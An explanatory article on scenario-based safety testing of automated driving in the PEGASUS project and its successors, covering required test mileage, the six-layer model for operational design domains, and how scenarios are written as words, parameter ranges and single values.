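# Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving in the PEGASUS Project and Its Successors

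## What PEGASUS set out to solve, and the projects that followed it

PEGASUS, a German research project on the safety testing of self-driving cars, ran from January 2016 to June 2019. Its partners (car makers, suppliers, a testing organisation and research institutes) worked out how a manufacturer could show that a car driving itself on the motorway is safe enough to sell. In their method, scenario-based testing, engineers collect the kinds of traffic event the car will meet, vary them systematically and test the car against them, mostly in simulation. Later projects extended the method to city traffic, and parts of it have entered standards and approval rules.

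### Automated driving systems, domains and scenarios

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least for part of a trip, without a human watching the road. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the important boundary for safety testing is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver supervises it constantly and remains responsible. In a Level 3 car, the driver may read or answer email but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system does not need a driver to take over as long as it stays within its intended conditions. A Level 5 system has no limits on where and when it can drive.

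A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, traffic, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A claim that the system is safe applies only within its ODD, so whoever defines the ODD also decides how much the tests have to cover.

Testers of assistance systems check whether a driver can correct the car's mistakes, and they assume the driver is competent because the licensing authority has already tested that. From Level 3 upwards nobody is watching the road, so testers can no longer rely on the driver. Steininger (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a talk on PEGASUS from the testing organisation TÜV SÜD, describes a car approaching the tail of a traffic jam in the rain, on a bend of a three-lane motorway. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the last vehicles in the jam, 200 m ahead, are moving at 30 km/h, they will collide in about ten seconds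 unless someone brakes. A driver absorbed in a newspaper may need much of that time to understand the situation, and a shorter gap would leave no time for a handover. In *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues (2017) concluded more generally that the system has to resolve even highly critical events alone, because they unfold faster than any acceptable handover.

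A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, the road users and their relations at one moment, here the wet bend, the jam, and the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test) in the middle lane 200 m behind the jam. A scenario is the development over time through a sequence of scenes, here from the first sight of the jam until the ego vehicle has slowed to the jam's speed, changed lanes or hit it. Other work uses these terms more loosely. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) proposed a basic vocabulary for the field, but *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still listed inconsistent definitions of scene, situation and scenario among the things that complicate testing.

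### Why test kilometres cannot supply the proof

Car makers have traditionally backed up their safety claims by driving many test kilometres. Mercedes-Benz covered 36 million before it released one generation of its E-Class. The obvious test for a self-driving car, comparing its accident count with that of human drivers, would take far more driving because people have very few fatal accidents on motorways. Steininger gives an average of 614 million km between fatal accidents on German motorways and derives a test distance of 6.14 billion km, which would take a hundred cars 70 years of driving at 100 km/h day and night.

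The factor of ten between the two figures goes back to Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner of TU Darmstadt, whose 2015 argument Pütz and colleagues cite. It treats fatal accidents as independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The number of accidents over a given distance then follows the Poisson distribution: where one expects λ accidents, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is

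$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

A good test result has to be one that a system no safer than human drivers would rarely achieve by luck, and "rarely" conventionally means at most 5% of the time. It should also be a result that a really safer system has a fair chance of achieving. Both conditions push the distance up, as the formula shows for three possible tests:

| Test distance | Pass mark (fatal accidents) | Chance that a system only as safe as humans passes | Chance that a system twice as safe passes |
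|---|---|---|---|
| 614 million km | 0 | 37% | 61% |
| 1.84 billion km | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 6.14 billion km | 5 or fewer | 7% | 62% |

In the shortest test, a record of no fatal accidents is very weak evidence of safety, since more than a third of systems that are only as safe as human drivers would achieve it. Such a record is convincing at three times the distance, but a system twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail that test. It would have to be about 4.3 times as safe to have an even chance of passing. At ten times the distance, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average and the system that is twice as safe would have five. Human drivers would have five or fewer about 7% of the time, slightly above the conventional 5% limit. Reaching exactly 5% with the same pass mark would take 10.5 times the distance, or about 6.45 billion km.

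Steininger describes the target of this test as halving the human risk with 95% confidence, but the calculation supports a weaker claim. It gives a system that is in fact twice as safe as human drivers a better-than-even chance of showing that it is safer than them at all. To show that its risk is at most half the human one, a system could have at most one fatal accident in the 6.14 billion km, and a system with exactly half the human rate would achieve that only 4% of the time. The famous figure of 6.14 billion km is therefore, if anything, too low.

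The required test distance also depends on the type of road. Across all German roads, people drove about 210 million km per fatal accident in 2012, which by the same reasoning gives 2.1 billion test kilometres. Motorways have fewer fatal accidents per kilometre, so a motorway function needs roughly three times that distance, even though it looks the easiest to automate.

Pütz and colleagues put the necessary distance at 240 million km "or even more". This is far less than 6.14 billion km because it is based on accidents with injuries, which are much more common than fatal ones, so testers can record enough of them in less driving. The result then applies to injury accidents in general, and a system could do well on that measure and still have an unusually high share of fatal crashes.

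Even if a manufacturer drove that far, the result would apply to only one version of the system. The Poisson calculation assumes a constant accident rate, and the next software version's rate is unknown until it has driven the same distance. Fixing one part of the software can cause a fault in another. Pütz and colleagues therefore expected functional changes to require repeating the whole test, which a manufacturer that updates its software every few months would never finish.

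The PEGASUS partners did not expect scenarios to eliminate this statistical problem. Steininger states that no valid statistical proof of the expected safety is available before a system comes to market, and concludes that observation in the field has to follow the release. Continental Teves' *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht* (2019), the supplier's final report on its share of the work, likewise finds that some statistical uncertainty remains at the start of production, regardless of prior testing. Continental proposed making the market introduction strategy part of the development process. Before release, scenario-based testing can offer a reasoned argument, with evidence for each step, instead of an accident count.

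### The project and its test function

In a 2018 PEGASUS presentation, Thomas Form of Volkswagen summed up the project in two questions: what performance should people expect of an automated vehicle, and how can anyone verify that it performs that well consistently? Seventeen partners worked on these questions for 42 months, putting in about 149 person-years. The budget was 34.5 million euros, including a 16.3 million euro subsidy from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. The partners included Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, TÜV SÜD, several smaller engineering and simulation firms, TU Darmstadt, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which ran the project office.

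Part of the aim was for competitors to do this together. Until then each manufacturer had its own release procedure, and according to DLR's *PEGASUS* page the partners wanted one approach that would judge all vehicles by the same criteria. Pütz and colleagues note that sharing data also saves money, because nobody has to record a new data set for every new system. An advisory board was meant to make the result acceptable outside the industry as well, with members from three federal ministries, the car industry's association VDA and the motoring club ADAC.

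The partners chose a "highway chauffeur" as their test object, a Level 3 function for motorways and motorway-like roads with lane markings. It drives at 0 to 130 km/h, follows other vehicles through stop-and-go traffic, changes lanes without help, and brakes or evades in an emergency. Its ODD excludes roadworks, entering and leaving the motorway, and extreme weather. Reaching the tail of a traffic jam at 130 km/h is among the more demanding situations it does cover.

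Continental Teves reports that the project treated this function as a black box throughout, testing how the vehicle behaved without examining its internal architecture. This suits a method meant for every manufacturer, since no company has to open its software to the others. However, if a test shows the car braking too late for the jam, it gives little help in deciding whether the radar missed the last vehicle or the planning software reacted too slowly. Black-box testing also offers no way to check a new sensor on its own.

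Steininger separates a necessary condition for automated driving to be safe enough from a sufficient one. The necessary condition is that developers follow the recognised safety standards, ISO 26262 for faults in the electronics and ISO/PAS 21448 for hazards that arise without a fault. To meet the sufficient condition, the system should also be expected to have a positive balance of risk compared with human driving, a criterion he takes from the June 2017 report of the German government's ethics commission on automated driving. The second condition is harder to test, and the partners designed their method to address it.

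### The method from data to safety argument

By February 2019 the partners had drawn the method as a flow chart with twenty numbered elements, starting from a use case (here the highway chauffeur) and ending in a safety argument. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which considers PEGASUS as a possible model for farm machinery, groups the elements into five steps that are easier to follow.

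The first step is to process data from sources such as test drives, driving-simulator experiments, accident databases and studies in which ordinary people drive cars fitted with measuring equipment. Software converts the recordings to a common format, finds the stretches in which, for example, a car closes in on slow traffic, and assigns each stretch to a scenario type. Many such approaches together show how fast people drive towards a jam and how far away they are when they begin to brake. In parallel, experts derive scenarios systematically from their knowledge of the use case, so that the collection does not depend only on what the sensors happened to record.

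The second step, requirements, turns laws, standards, guidelines and findings about human driving ability into criteria for passing or failing a test. For the traffic jam, these criteria might concern the distance the car has to keep and the collisions it has to avoid.

A shared database then brings the two strands together. It holds scenarios with ranges of values for parameters such as speed, distance and rainfall, an intermediate stage between a description in words and a fully specified test. It organizes their contents using a six-layer model that runs from the road itself to digital information. Adding the pass criteria to the scenarios gives the database a space of possible test cases.

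In the fourth step, assessment, engineers select tests from this space and run most of them in simulation. A program can vary the speed of the ego vehicle and the position of the jam over thousands of runs to search for combinations that end in a crash. Engineers run a smaller selection on the proving ground, where a real car drives up behind a slow vehicle under automatic control. Test drives in real traffic follow guidelines for route, weather and time of day but are not directly linked to the catalogued test cases. They are meant to reveal unexpected situations, and the recordings go back into the database.

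The last step is to assess risk from the evaluated results and use that assessment in the safety argument, where every piece of evidence must support a stated goal.

This chain is only as good as the collection of scenarios at its start. A car can pass every test in the database and still meet a situation on the road that the database lacks. Pütz and colleagues write that the sign-off depends strongly on showing completeness, and that the database approach still needs methods to show it. They argue that a structured search for gaps is a more sensible use of effort than sheer mileage. The mileage needed to show safety is known and impractical to drive, so their argument seems right as far as it goes, but PEGASUS left partly open how to show that the database is complete.

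### SET Level and VVM: simulation and the city

Two German projects took over as PEGASUS was ending. *Application of SET Level results in the VVMethods Project* (Galbas, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) describes them as parts of one "PEGASUS family" that divided the work. SET Level (March 2019 to October 2022, 20 partners) worked on simulation. VVM, short for Verification and Validation Methods (July 2019 to June 2023, 21 to 23 partners depending on the source), developed the overall method for showing safety. Both covered Levels 3 to 5 in urban traffic.

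City traffic is much more varied than motorway traffic, where everyone travels in the same direction and nobody is on foot. An urban junction has pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights, oncoming cars turning across traffic, and parked vans that hide any of these from view. PEGASUS VVM's *From PEGASUS to VVM* (2022) gives this variety of road users and events as the reason for the new project, and names urban intersections as its use case.

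SET Level supplied a simulation architecture in which engineers can combine separate models of sensors, vehicles and traffic with the driving function under test. It also worked on how to decide when a simulation can be trusted. In the joint procedure that Galbas and colleagues describe, the developer first writes down the claim that a simulation is meant to support, then derives from it how accurate each model must be. Together with VVM, the project specified models of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, by listing the physical causes that can make it miss an object, such as a dull surface or particles in the air. The test of the car approaching the jam in the rain would be worthless if the simulated sensor always detected the last vehicle.

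VVM changed the method in several ways. It analysed which combinations of influences make city traffic critical, in order to reduce the test space. ASAM's *V&V Methods (VVM)*, an overview from a standards organisation for automotive development and testing, also describes a concept that applies to subsystems and components as well as to the whole vehicle, so that developers can validate a new component in independent tests and avoid labour-intensive test drives. This partly addresses the problem of the count restarting whenever the car changes. If the argument for the whole car consists of separate arguments about its parts, developers who fit a new radar have to revisit only some of them, provided the parts do not interact in ways that the argument has overlooked.

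The third addition concerns the safety argument, whose layers PEGASUS had sketched. VVM worked out a structure that a manufacturer can use to explain to an authority, such as the Federal Motor Transport Authority, why the system deals adequately with unacceptable risks. A central claim is that a large but finite set of scenarios represents the whole ODD. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) calls VVM the most advanced approach to extending the V-model, the usual development scheme in which specification runs down one arm of a V and testing runs up the other.

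In VVM's closing statement, *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper*, Galbas, Nolte and colleagues (2024) make the bolder claim that the approach makes it possible to prove the safety of an automated driving system convincingly. They acknowledge that the concepts behind the argument are not fully formalised and that a significant number of real-world tests remain, and they leave the application of the safety case to concrete ODDs for future work. VVM therefore seems to have delivered a structure for the proof, which a manufacturer still has to fill in for a specific car and location.

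### European projects and the work running in 2026

SUNRISE, an EU-funded project led by the Spanish engineering company IDIADA, ran from September 2022 to August 2025. It developed alongside the PEGASUS family rather than out of it. Its partners compared existing safety assurance frameworks from around the world and built a common European one. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, this framework consists of a method for selecting scenarios and distributing them among virtual, mixed and physical tests, a toolchain that defines a modular simulation set-up, and a data framework. The data framework goes furthest beyond PEGASUS, whose German partners filled one central database. SUNRISE lets a user send a single query to many external scenario databases and draw the relevant scenarios from all of them.

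| Project | Period | Partners | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | January 2016 – June 2019 | 17 | Level 3 on motorways, basic method |
| SET Level | March 2019 – October 2022 | 20 | Simulation for urban traffic, Levels 3–5 |
| VVM | July 2019 – June 2023 | 21–23 | Safety argument for urban junctions, Levels 3–5 |
| SUNRISE | September 2022 – August 2025 | 21 (+2) | European assurance framework |
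| SYNERGIES | June 2024 – May 2027 | 28 | European exchange of scenarios and tools |
| CONTROL | October 2025 – September 2028 | 24 | Rare events, road and rail |

SYNERGIES, also led by IDIADA and with a budget of 18.6 million euros, is applying the SUNRISE framework. It connects the European projects with the German ones, as CCAM Partnership's *SYNERGIES* page lists VVM among the sources of its scenario data, along with collections such as the Safety Pool database and StreetWise. The project's platform went live in July 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *SYNERGIES Platform Goes Live* (2026), it combines a "dataspace", through which users reach scenarios in connected databases, with a marketplace for data sets and software tools. Users can filter by ODD, so a team developing a motorway function could in principle search several countries' data at once for scenarios in which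 a vehicle approaches a traffic jam. A second public release is due within months of the first.

In Germany, the direct successor to PEGASUS is CONTROL. TU Darmstadt's *BMWE Control started* (2025) explicitly places it in the tradition that PEGASUS began. Siemens and Valeo lead the consortium. Ulm University's *More safety in difficult traffic situations* puts the federal funding at 15.6 million euros, and the total budget is 29 million. The project addresses a weakness that PEGASUS left unresolved, which is that some events are missing from the catalogue. Its partners use the term "long tail" for situations that are too rare to test economically one by one but too frequent as a group to ignore.

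Their approach does part of the work while the vehicle is driving rather than before release. The vehicle is meant to assess continuously whether it can still operate safely, and to slow down or take other precautions when this is uncertain. Fraunhofer IKS's *CONTROL* page describes one part of this, a tool that measures in real time how far camera, radar and lidar contradict each other. On the wet motorway, the radar might report a stationary object where the camera detects only spray. Older analysis methods consider clearly identifiable faults, but this conflict can arise without one in either sensor. The consortium plans to test the resulting safety architecture in simulation, on test benches and in vehicles by September 2028.

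## Describing the operating domain in six layers

An ODD must be written down in enough detail that testers can draw tests from it and a car can detect when it is about to leave it. PEGASUS supplied the six-layer model for this purpose. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* notes that engineers can use the same six layers for the ODD and for the scenarios within it, which makes the two easier to compare.

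### Permitted conditions and courses of events

An ODD is a set of conditions. Under ISO 34501, these can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and features that the road or traffic must or must not have. An ODD could include "motorway, up to 130 km/h, day or night, no ice", for example. Unlike an ODD, a scenario has an order of events, such as one in which the ego vehicle comes round the wet bend, the jam comes into view, and the ego vehicle brakes. Countless scenarios fit within the same ODD.

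To find out whether a scenario belongs to an ODD, one can go through it scene by scene. If *c*(*t*) stands for the conditions at time *t* and *D* for the set of conditions that the ODD permits, the scenario lies inside the ODD when

$$c(t) \in D \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from start to finish.}$$

Testers also need scenarios that fail this check. If light rain turns into a cloudburst while the car approaches the jam, the scenario starts inside the ODD and ends outside it. Such scenarios are needed because the highway chauffeur specification, which Continental Teves summarises, requires the system to recognise its own limits and call the driver back with enough time in reserve, and scenarios that stay well inside those limits cannot test this.

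An ODD also does not specify what the car should do. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, treat this as a gap in safety validation and fill it with a list of 21 behaviours, eight of them for motorways. The list includes emergency braking and responding to a car that cuts in. Engineers can test a behaviour once they combine it with ODD conditions and a measure of success, for example changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a gap of two seconds. In the PEGASUS method, the measure of success comes from the separate requirements step, so the ODD need only describe conditions.

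### The six layers on a motorway

The most detailed definitions of the layers come from the VVM project. In *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) revised the PEGASUS scheme to also work in cities. This section follows their numbering.

Layer 1 is the road and everything permanent that guides traffic: the road's course, gradient and surface, the lane markings and the signs. In the traffic jam example, it contains the three lanes, the bend and the 100 km/h sign. Layer 2 contains the fixed structures beside the road that do not guide traffic, such as guard rails, bridges, walls and trees. In the example, a bridge pier on the inside of the bend may hide the jam.

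Layer 3 covers temporary changes to the road and roadside, such as cones and extra markings at roadworks or a fallen tree lying across a lane. Layer 4 covers moving objects, including anything that could move but stands still throughout the scenario. An excavator at the roadworks therefore belongs to Layer 4 rather than Layer 3, as do the ego vehicle and the vehicles in a traffic jam.

Layer 5 is the environment, meaning weather, light and the weather's effect on the road surface. Rainwater on the road belongs to Layer 5, while the asphalt under it belongs to Layer 1. Layer 6 is digital information, such as radio messages between vehicles, mobile network coverage and the current state of switchable signs. A variable speed limit sign on a motorway gantry is in Layer 1, but the limit it currently displays is in Layer 6. If another car sends a warning about a traffic jam, the jam is in Layer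 4 and the warning is in Layer 6. Because the two are described separately, testers can write a scenario in which the warning gives the wrong position for the jam.

Nothing in the first three layers changes during a scenario, but anything in the other three may. An object can therefore change layers. A tree standing beside the road is in Layer 2, a falling tree is in Layer 4, and a tree already lying on the road when the scenario starts is in Layer 3. This separation lets engineers who record traffic at one place many times describe the road once and reuse the description. The common file formats for simulation separate the road from the events in the same way.

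The layers also let testers leave out details that a test doesn't need. To test a motion planner, which chooses the car's path, they may need only the road, its signs and the other vehicles. Tests of perception need far more. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) covers only how cars perceive the moving objects of Layer 4, but concludes that the properties of every other layer matter because they can affect how well the sensors detect those objects.

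Scholtes and colleagues restrict the model to what an outside observer could establish. It omits goals, expected behaviour and properties that exist only from one road user's position. Whether a truck hides the jam depends on where the ego vehicle is, so the model contains the positions of all three and leaves software to calculate the view. The model also omits the friction coefficient, a measure of grip, because it depends on the tyre as well as the road. This keeps the description objective, but grip is one of the conditions that makers of a motorway function would most like to set limits on.

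### From four layers to six

The idea of layers goes back to a 2013 paper by Schuldt and colleagues at TU Braunschweig, and Schuldt refined it in a 2017 doctoral thesis. According to Scholtes and colleagues, the thesis had four layers: the basic road network, adaptations of it to a particular situation, the actors, and the environment. The second layer mixed permanent things such as signs and buildings with temporary roadworks. A layer could influence only the layers ranked below it. The later versions sensibly dropped this restriction, since heavy traffic can lead the authorities to open the hard shoulder, and rain changes how people drive.

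The fifth layer grew out of earlier work by Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer on an unmanned protective vehicle for the hard shoulder. They had generated scenes for its hazard analysis by combining entries from a database, but many of the scenes were physically impossible or made no sense because the database did not record which values go together. Their 2017 paper, *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, therefore proposed an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and the relations between them that software can reason with. The ontology can include, for example, the fact that German motorways have separate speed limits for individual lanes only where there are at least three lanes in each direction. The paper put permanent traffic infrastructure and temporary changes in separate layers so that such rules could be attached cleanly.

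In 2018 Bock and colleagues added digital information as the sixth layer, and PEGASUS had its model. Scholtes and colleagues then rearranged the first two layers, because a city street has so many buildings, trees and lamp posts that these needed a layer to themselves. As a result, the same object can have a different number in different documents:

| | Schuldt, four layers | Bagschik, five layers | PEGASUS, six layers | Scholtes, six layers |
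|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Speed limit sign | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Roadworks | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other vehicles | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rain | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Radio warning of a jam | – | – | 6 | 6 |

Lane markings are listed twice because Bagschik and colleagues treat them as part of the road layout in the first layer and as a way of expressing traffic rules in the second.

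Researchers also disagree about what counts as "temporary". Bagschik and colleagues set the limit at one day, after which a change counts as permanent. Scholtes and colleagues object that roadworks usually last longer. They looked for a better limit in German regulations and found several. Structures need a special permit after three months in one place, and one category of temporary road marking covers those that stay for more than 180 days. They recommend deciding case by case. This matters for an ODD because a manufacturer that excludes "temporary lane layouts" has to know whether that includes a two-year motorway widening.

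### What an ODD can limit

A limit in an ODD is useful only if the car can find out about the condition early enough to respond. This is easy for most of Layers 1 and 2, because a map shows before the trip which roads have separate carriageways and where the tunnels are. Temporary changes are harder because maps lag behind them, but advance signs and traffic messages often give some warning. Weather mostly changes over minutes rather than seconds, so a car that can measure it has time for a handover. The car can also check whether it has a current map and a data connection.

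The ODD can only partly constrain moving objects. It can limit the ego vehicle's speed, and specifying the road type narrows down which road users to expect, but it can hardly limit what those road users do. A condition such as "No vehicle cuts in less than 10 m ahead" would be useless, because by the time it fails the car is already in the emergency and has no driver to hand over to. Cut-ins, sudden braking and sloppy merging therefore have to appear in the scenarios, where testers can vary them and account for how often they occur.

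Even the kinds of road user expected in the ODD are only the usual ones. Shinde and colleagues describe the motorway as a vehicle-only domain, and the chauffeur's specification likewise assumes "practically no" pedestrians or cyclists. But the specification's scenarios also include pedestrians in a traffic jam, wrong-way drivers and a cola can on the road. The chauffeur still has to avoid someone who gets out of a car at the tail of a jam.

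### The highway chauffeur's ODD

Most of the conditions in the chauffeur's specification fit the six layers easily, although the eight partners who wrote it did not organize them by layer. The table draws on Continental Teves's summary and the project's presentations.

| Layer | Included or assumed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Road and traffic guidance | Motorways and similar roads that meet German standards; separate carriageways; lane markings; traffic lights only before tunnels | Other roads; driving onto or off the motorway |
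| 2 Roadside structures | Guard rails in front of bridge piers, trees and slopes; usually game fences | – |
| 3 Temporary changes | Narrowed carriageways; hard shoulder opened to traffic | Roadworks (probably) |
| 4 Moving objects | Ego vehicle at 0–130 km/h; stop-and-go traffic; trucks and motorcycles | Ego vehicle with a trailer |
| 5 Environment | Day and night; normal weather | Very slippery roads; very poor visibility |
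| 6 Digital information | Map data and current traffic information from a server | – |

Entering and leaving the motorway do not fit neatly into the six layers, because they are manoeuvres of the ego vehicle rather than features of the road. The 2018 PEGASUS slides mention only leaving, Steininger's 2019 slides add entering, and Continental Teves excludes both. The exclusion applies only to the ego vehicle. Other cars still join and leave at the junctions it passes, so slip roads remain among the chauffeur's scenarios.

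The partners probably excluded roadworks, though this is less certain. Both sets of slides list construction sites next to extreme weather and apart from the basic functions, which suggests exclusion. However, Continental Teves's list of exclusions does not mention roadworks, and an engineer with only that list could reasonably conclude that they were included. The car does receive traffic information about roadworks ahead, but a system would need this whether it drove through them or handed over to the driver beforehand.

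### Descriptions that software can check

ASAM OpenODD, a format for machine-readable ODDs, handles such omissions by making the author choose a default. In restrictive mode, anything the author has not listed is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode it is inside. The Continental list would therefore exclude roadworks in restrictive mode and include them in permissive mode. Authors can set the mode for the whole ODD or for a single attribute. For a safety claim, the restrictive default seems preferable, since forgetting a condition then makes the system less available instead of allowing it to operate where nobody has tested it.

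OpenODD sorts conditions into three groups: scenery, environment and dynamic objects. The international standard ISO 34503 uses essentially the same groups in its taxonomy, or hierarchical list of terms. The first three PEGASUS layers correspond to scenery, Layer 4 to the dynamic elements and Layer 5 to the environment. Digital information has no main group and appears as the attribute "connectivity". The taxonomy helps two companies mean the same thing by "junction" or "fog", but it relies on natural language and has no standard exchange format, so software can do little with it until someone encodes it.

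In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) used Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuring software, to turn the ISO taxonomy into a template. Every attribute in the template has a type and, where it makes sense, a range and a default value. Lane width, for instance, must be a number between 2.7 and 3.2 m. Direction of travel must be right-hand or left-hand and has no default, so whoever writes the ODD must enter one. The software then reports wrong types, values outside the range and missing entries, and it can export the finished ODD to formats that other tools read. Pkl also handles conditions that depend on each other, such as a lane width above 2.6 m wherever the ODD includes trucks.

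These checks show that the description is complete and well formed, but not that its limits are sensible. The lane widths in the PEGASUS traffic jam example run from 2 to 4 m, and the Pkl template would reject more than half of that range until someone changed it. Skoglund and colleagues also want such a language to support checking whether a scenario stays within the ODD throughout, which would be more useful.

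The six-layer model is an informal list of categories. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds on it to create a formal ontology for urban traffic, with defined entities, properties and relations. Software called a reasoner can then find contradictions between statements that are each valid alone. For example, it could flag a two-lane carriageway with separate speed limits for each lane, which a range check would accept.

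### How a description goes wrong

Vague wording is the most obvious fault. The chauffeur's ODD includes "normal" weather and excludes "extremely" bad conditions. Bosch, which reviewed the specification as a project partner, added that the system may be active only when the weather does not restrict visibility too much, according to its *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht* (2020). A tester cannot tell from this wording whether fog with 150 m of visibility is inside the ODD. "Heavy rain" is equally vague. Rainfall in the traffic jam example ranges from 0.1 to 10 mm per hour, and two teams could disagree about whether the upper end is normal weather and both claim to have tested the whole ODD. A numerical limit settles this only if the ODD also specifies how to measure rainfall, because an hourly average can obscure a two-minute cloudburst.

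Even a precise limit is useless if the car cannot measure the condition, or cannot measure it in time. Bosch found two such limits in an early version of the specification. The system was supposed to recognise a wet road from the rain sensor or from the driver switching on the wipers. But a driver who is reading will not switch on the wipers, and Bosch considered the sensor too unreliable. The system was also supposed to estimate grip while driving and use it to derive a safe speed for bends. If it detects in the middle of a bend that the road is too slippery for its speed, it is too late to slow down. In both cases the partners switched to information sent to the car from outside. This solves the timing problem, but it makes a condition in Layer 5 depend on a service in Layer 6. An ODD that permits wet roads must then also require a working data connection, or state what the car does without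 one.

Attributes can also be harmless one by one and dangerous together. Suppose that an ODD permits speeds up to 130 km/h, wet roads, and visibility down to 150 m. If the last vehicle in the jam is stationary, the ego vehicle needs a stopping distance of

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t*<sub>r</sub> the delay before it brakes, μ the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a delay of half a second and illustrative friction values of 0.8 for a dry road and 0.4 for a wet one, the results are:

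| Speed | Road | Stopping distance | Stops within 150 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | Dry | 101 m | Yes |
| 100 km/h | Wet | 112 m | Yes |
| 130 km/h | Wet | 184 m | No |

All three cases satisfy every limit in the ODD, but in the third the car hits the jam even if its sensors and software work perfectly. Separate ranges cannot express how speed, visibility and grip interact. Either the ODD needs a rule that lowers the permitted speed as visibility and grip decrease, or the driving function has to slow down by itself and the testers have to confirm that it does. Languages with conditional rules, such as Pkl, can express the speed rule if someone has noticed the interaction.

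Finally, the road itself may not match the description. The chauffeur's specification assumes that "as a rule" markings are present and well maintained, and the surface is level and free of potholes. This is a fair description of German motorways in general, but the markings on a particular stretch may still have worn away. The authors evidently knew this, since their list of scenarios includes worn markings, tar seams that a camera could mistake for lines, and gaps in detection caused by dirt. Bosch added breakdowns where the driver has put the warning triangle in the wrong place or has not put one up.

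The mismatch grows when a manufacturer sells the function abroad. The chauffeur's ODD requires German road standards, and Scholtes and colleagues base the meaning of signs in Layer 1 on German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. A foreign motorway that looks the same on a map may have different signs, narrower lanes or no fence to keep out deer. The manufacturer has to survey the roads where it wants to sell the car and compare them with the written ODD attribute by attribute. Where they differ, it can exclude those roads or widen the ODD and test the additional conditions.

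## Writing a scenario as words, as parameter ranges and as single values

A simulator needs details that an ODD leaves open, such as each vehicle's position and speed. PEGASUS added them in stages. Engineers first describe a scenario in words, then replace the words with parameter ranges, and then pick one value for each parameter. The VVM project later added a stage in formal logic. Each translation can add something to the scenario or drop something from it.

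### Why one description was not enough

The three-level scheme comes from TU Braunschweig. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) went through the ISO 26262 development process and worked out what engineers need from a scenario in each phase.

In the concept phase, experts carry out a hazard analysis. They combine a driving situation with a malfunction, such as brakes failing as the car approaches a traffic jam. They rate each combination by how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm could be and how well the people involved could avert it. Experts have to discuss these scenarios, so they need them written in natural language. They also need an agreed vocabulary, because specialists differ in how much detail they put into a word like "vehicle".

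In system development, engineers turn a requirement such as "keep a safe distance" into a checkable distance in metres. A list of exact values for every possible situation would be far too long, so they summarise the values in ranges. They can then divide a range into the part where the system must work and the part where it need not. In the test phase, they need exact values again to make tests repeatable.

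| Phase | Requirements on the scenario |
|---|---|
| Concept | Natural language in the field's own terms; semi-formal structure |
| System development | Ranges for the parameters; formal notation that software can process |
| Testing | One exact value per parameter; no inconsistencies; efficient machine-readable format |

These requirements conflict in two places. Software handles natural language badly, and people cannot read compact data formats. A single description also cannot both leave a parameter open as a range and fix it at an exact value. Menzel and colleagues concluded that no single description could serve all three phases, so they proposed one for each: the functional scenario in words, the logical scenario in ranges, and the concrete scenario in single values.

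### The traffic jam at three levels

Steininger shows the traffic jam example at each level. The functional scenario is the familiar wet bend with its 100 km/h sign, in summer and with a jam that "moves slowly". The logical scenario turns this into ten parameters, and the concrete scenario gives each of them a value:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 2–4 m | 3 m |
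| Curve radius | 0.6–0.9 km | 0.7 km |
| Position of the traffic sign | 0–200 m | 150 m |
| End of the traffic jam | 10–200 m | 40 m |
| Speed of the jam | 0–30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Distance of the ego vehicle | 50–300 m | 200 m |
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 80–130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Temperature | 10–40 °C | 20 °C |
| Droplet size | 20–100 µm | 30 µm |
| Rainfall | 0.1–10 mm/h | 2 mm/h |

A word can become one parameter or several. "Rain", for example, needs a droplet size and an amount. Other words become relations. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (2019) describes software that does this conversion. It reads a functional scenario from an ontology, assigns parameters to each term and gives every parameter a valid default value.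 It also adds the dependencies that come from physics, the interactions in the scenario and the simulator's data formats.

The ranges do not quite match the words. A jam at 0 km/h is not "moving slowly", so the logical scenario includes stationary jams that the functional one leaves out. Raindrops are mostly larger than 500 µm, and the droplet sizes given are typical of fog, so a lidar simulation that used them would model fog instead of rain. The example also gives no reference points for its distances, so two engineers could easily build different scenes from the same list. If the ego vehicle's distance is its gap to the last vehicle in the jam, the separate value for the end of the jam presumably locates the jam along the bend.

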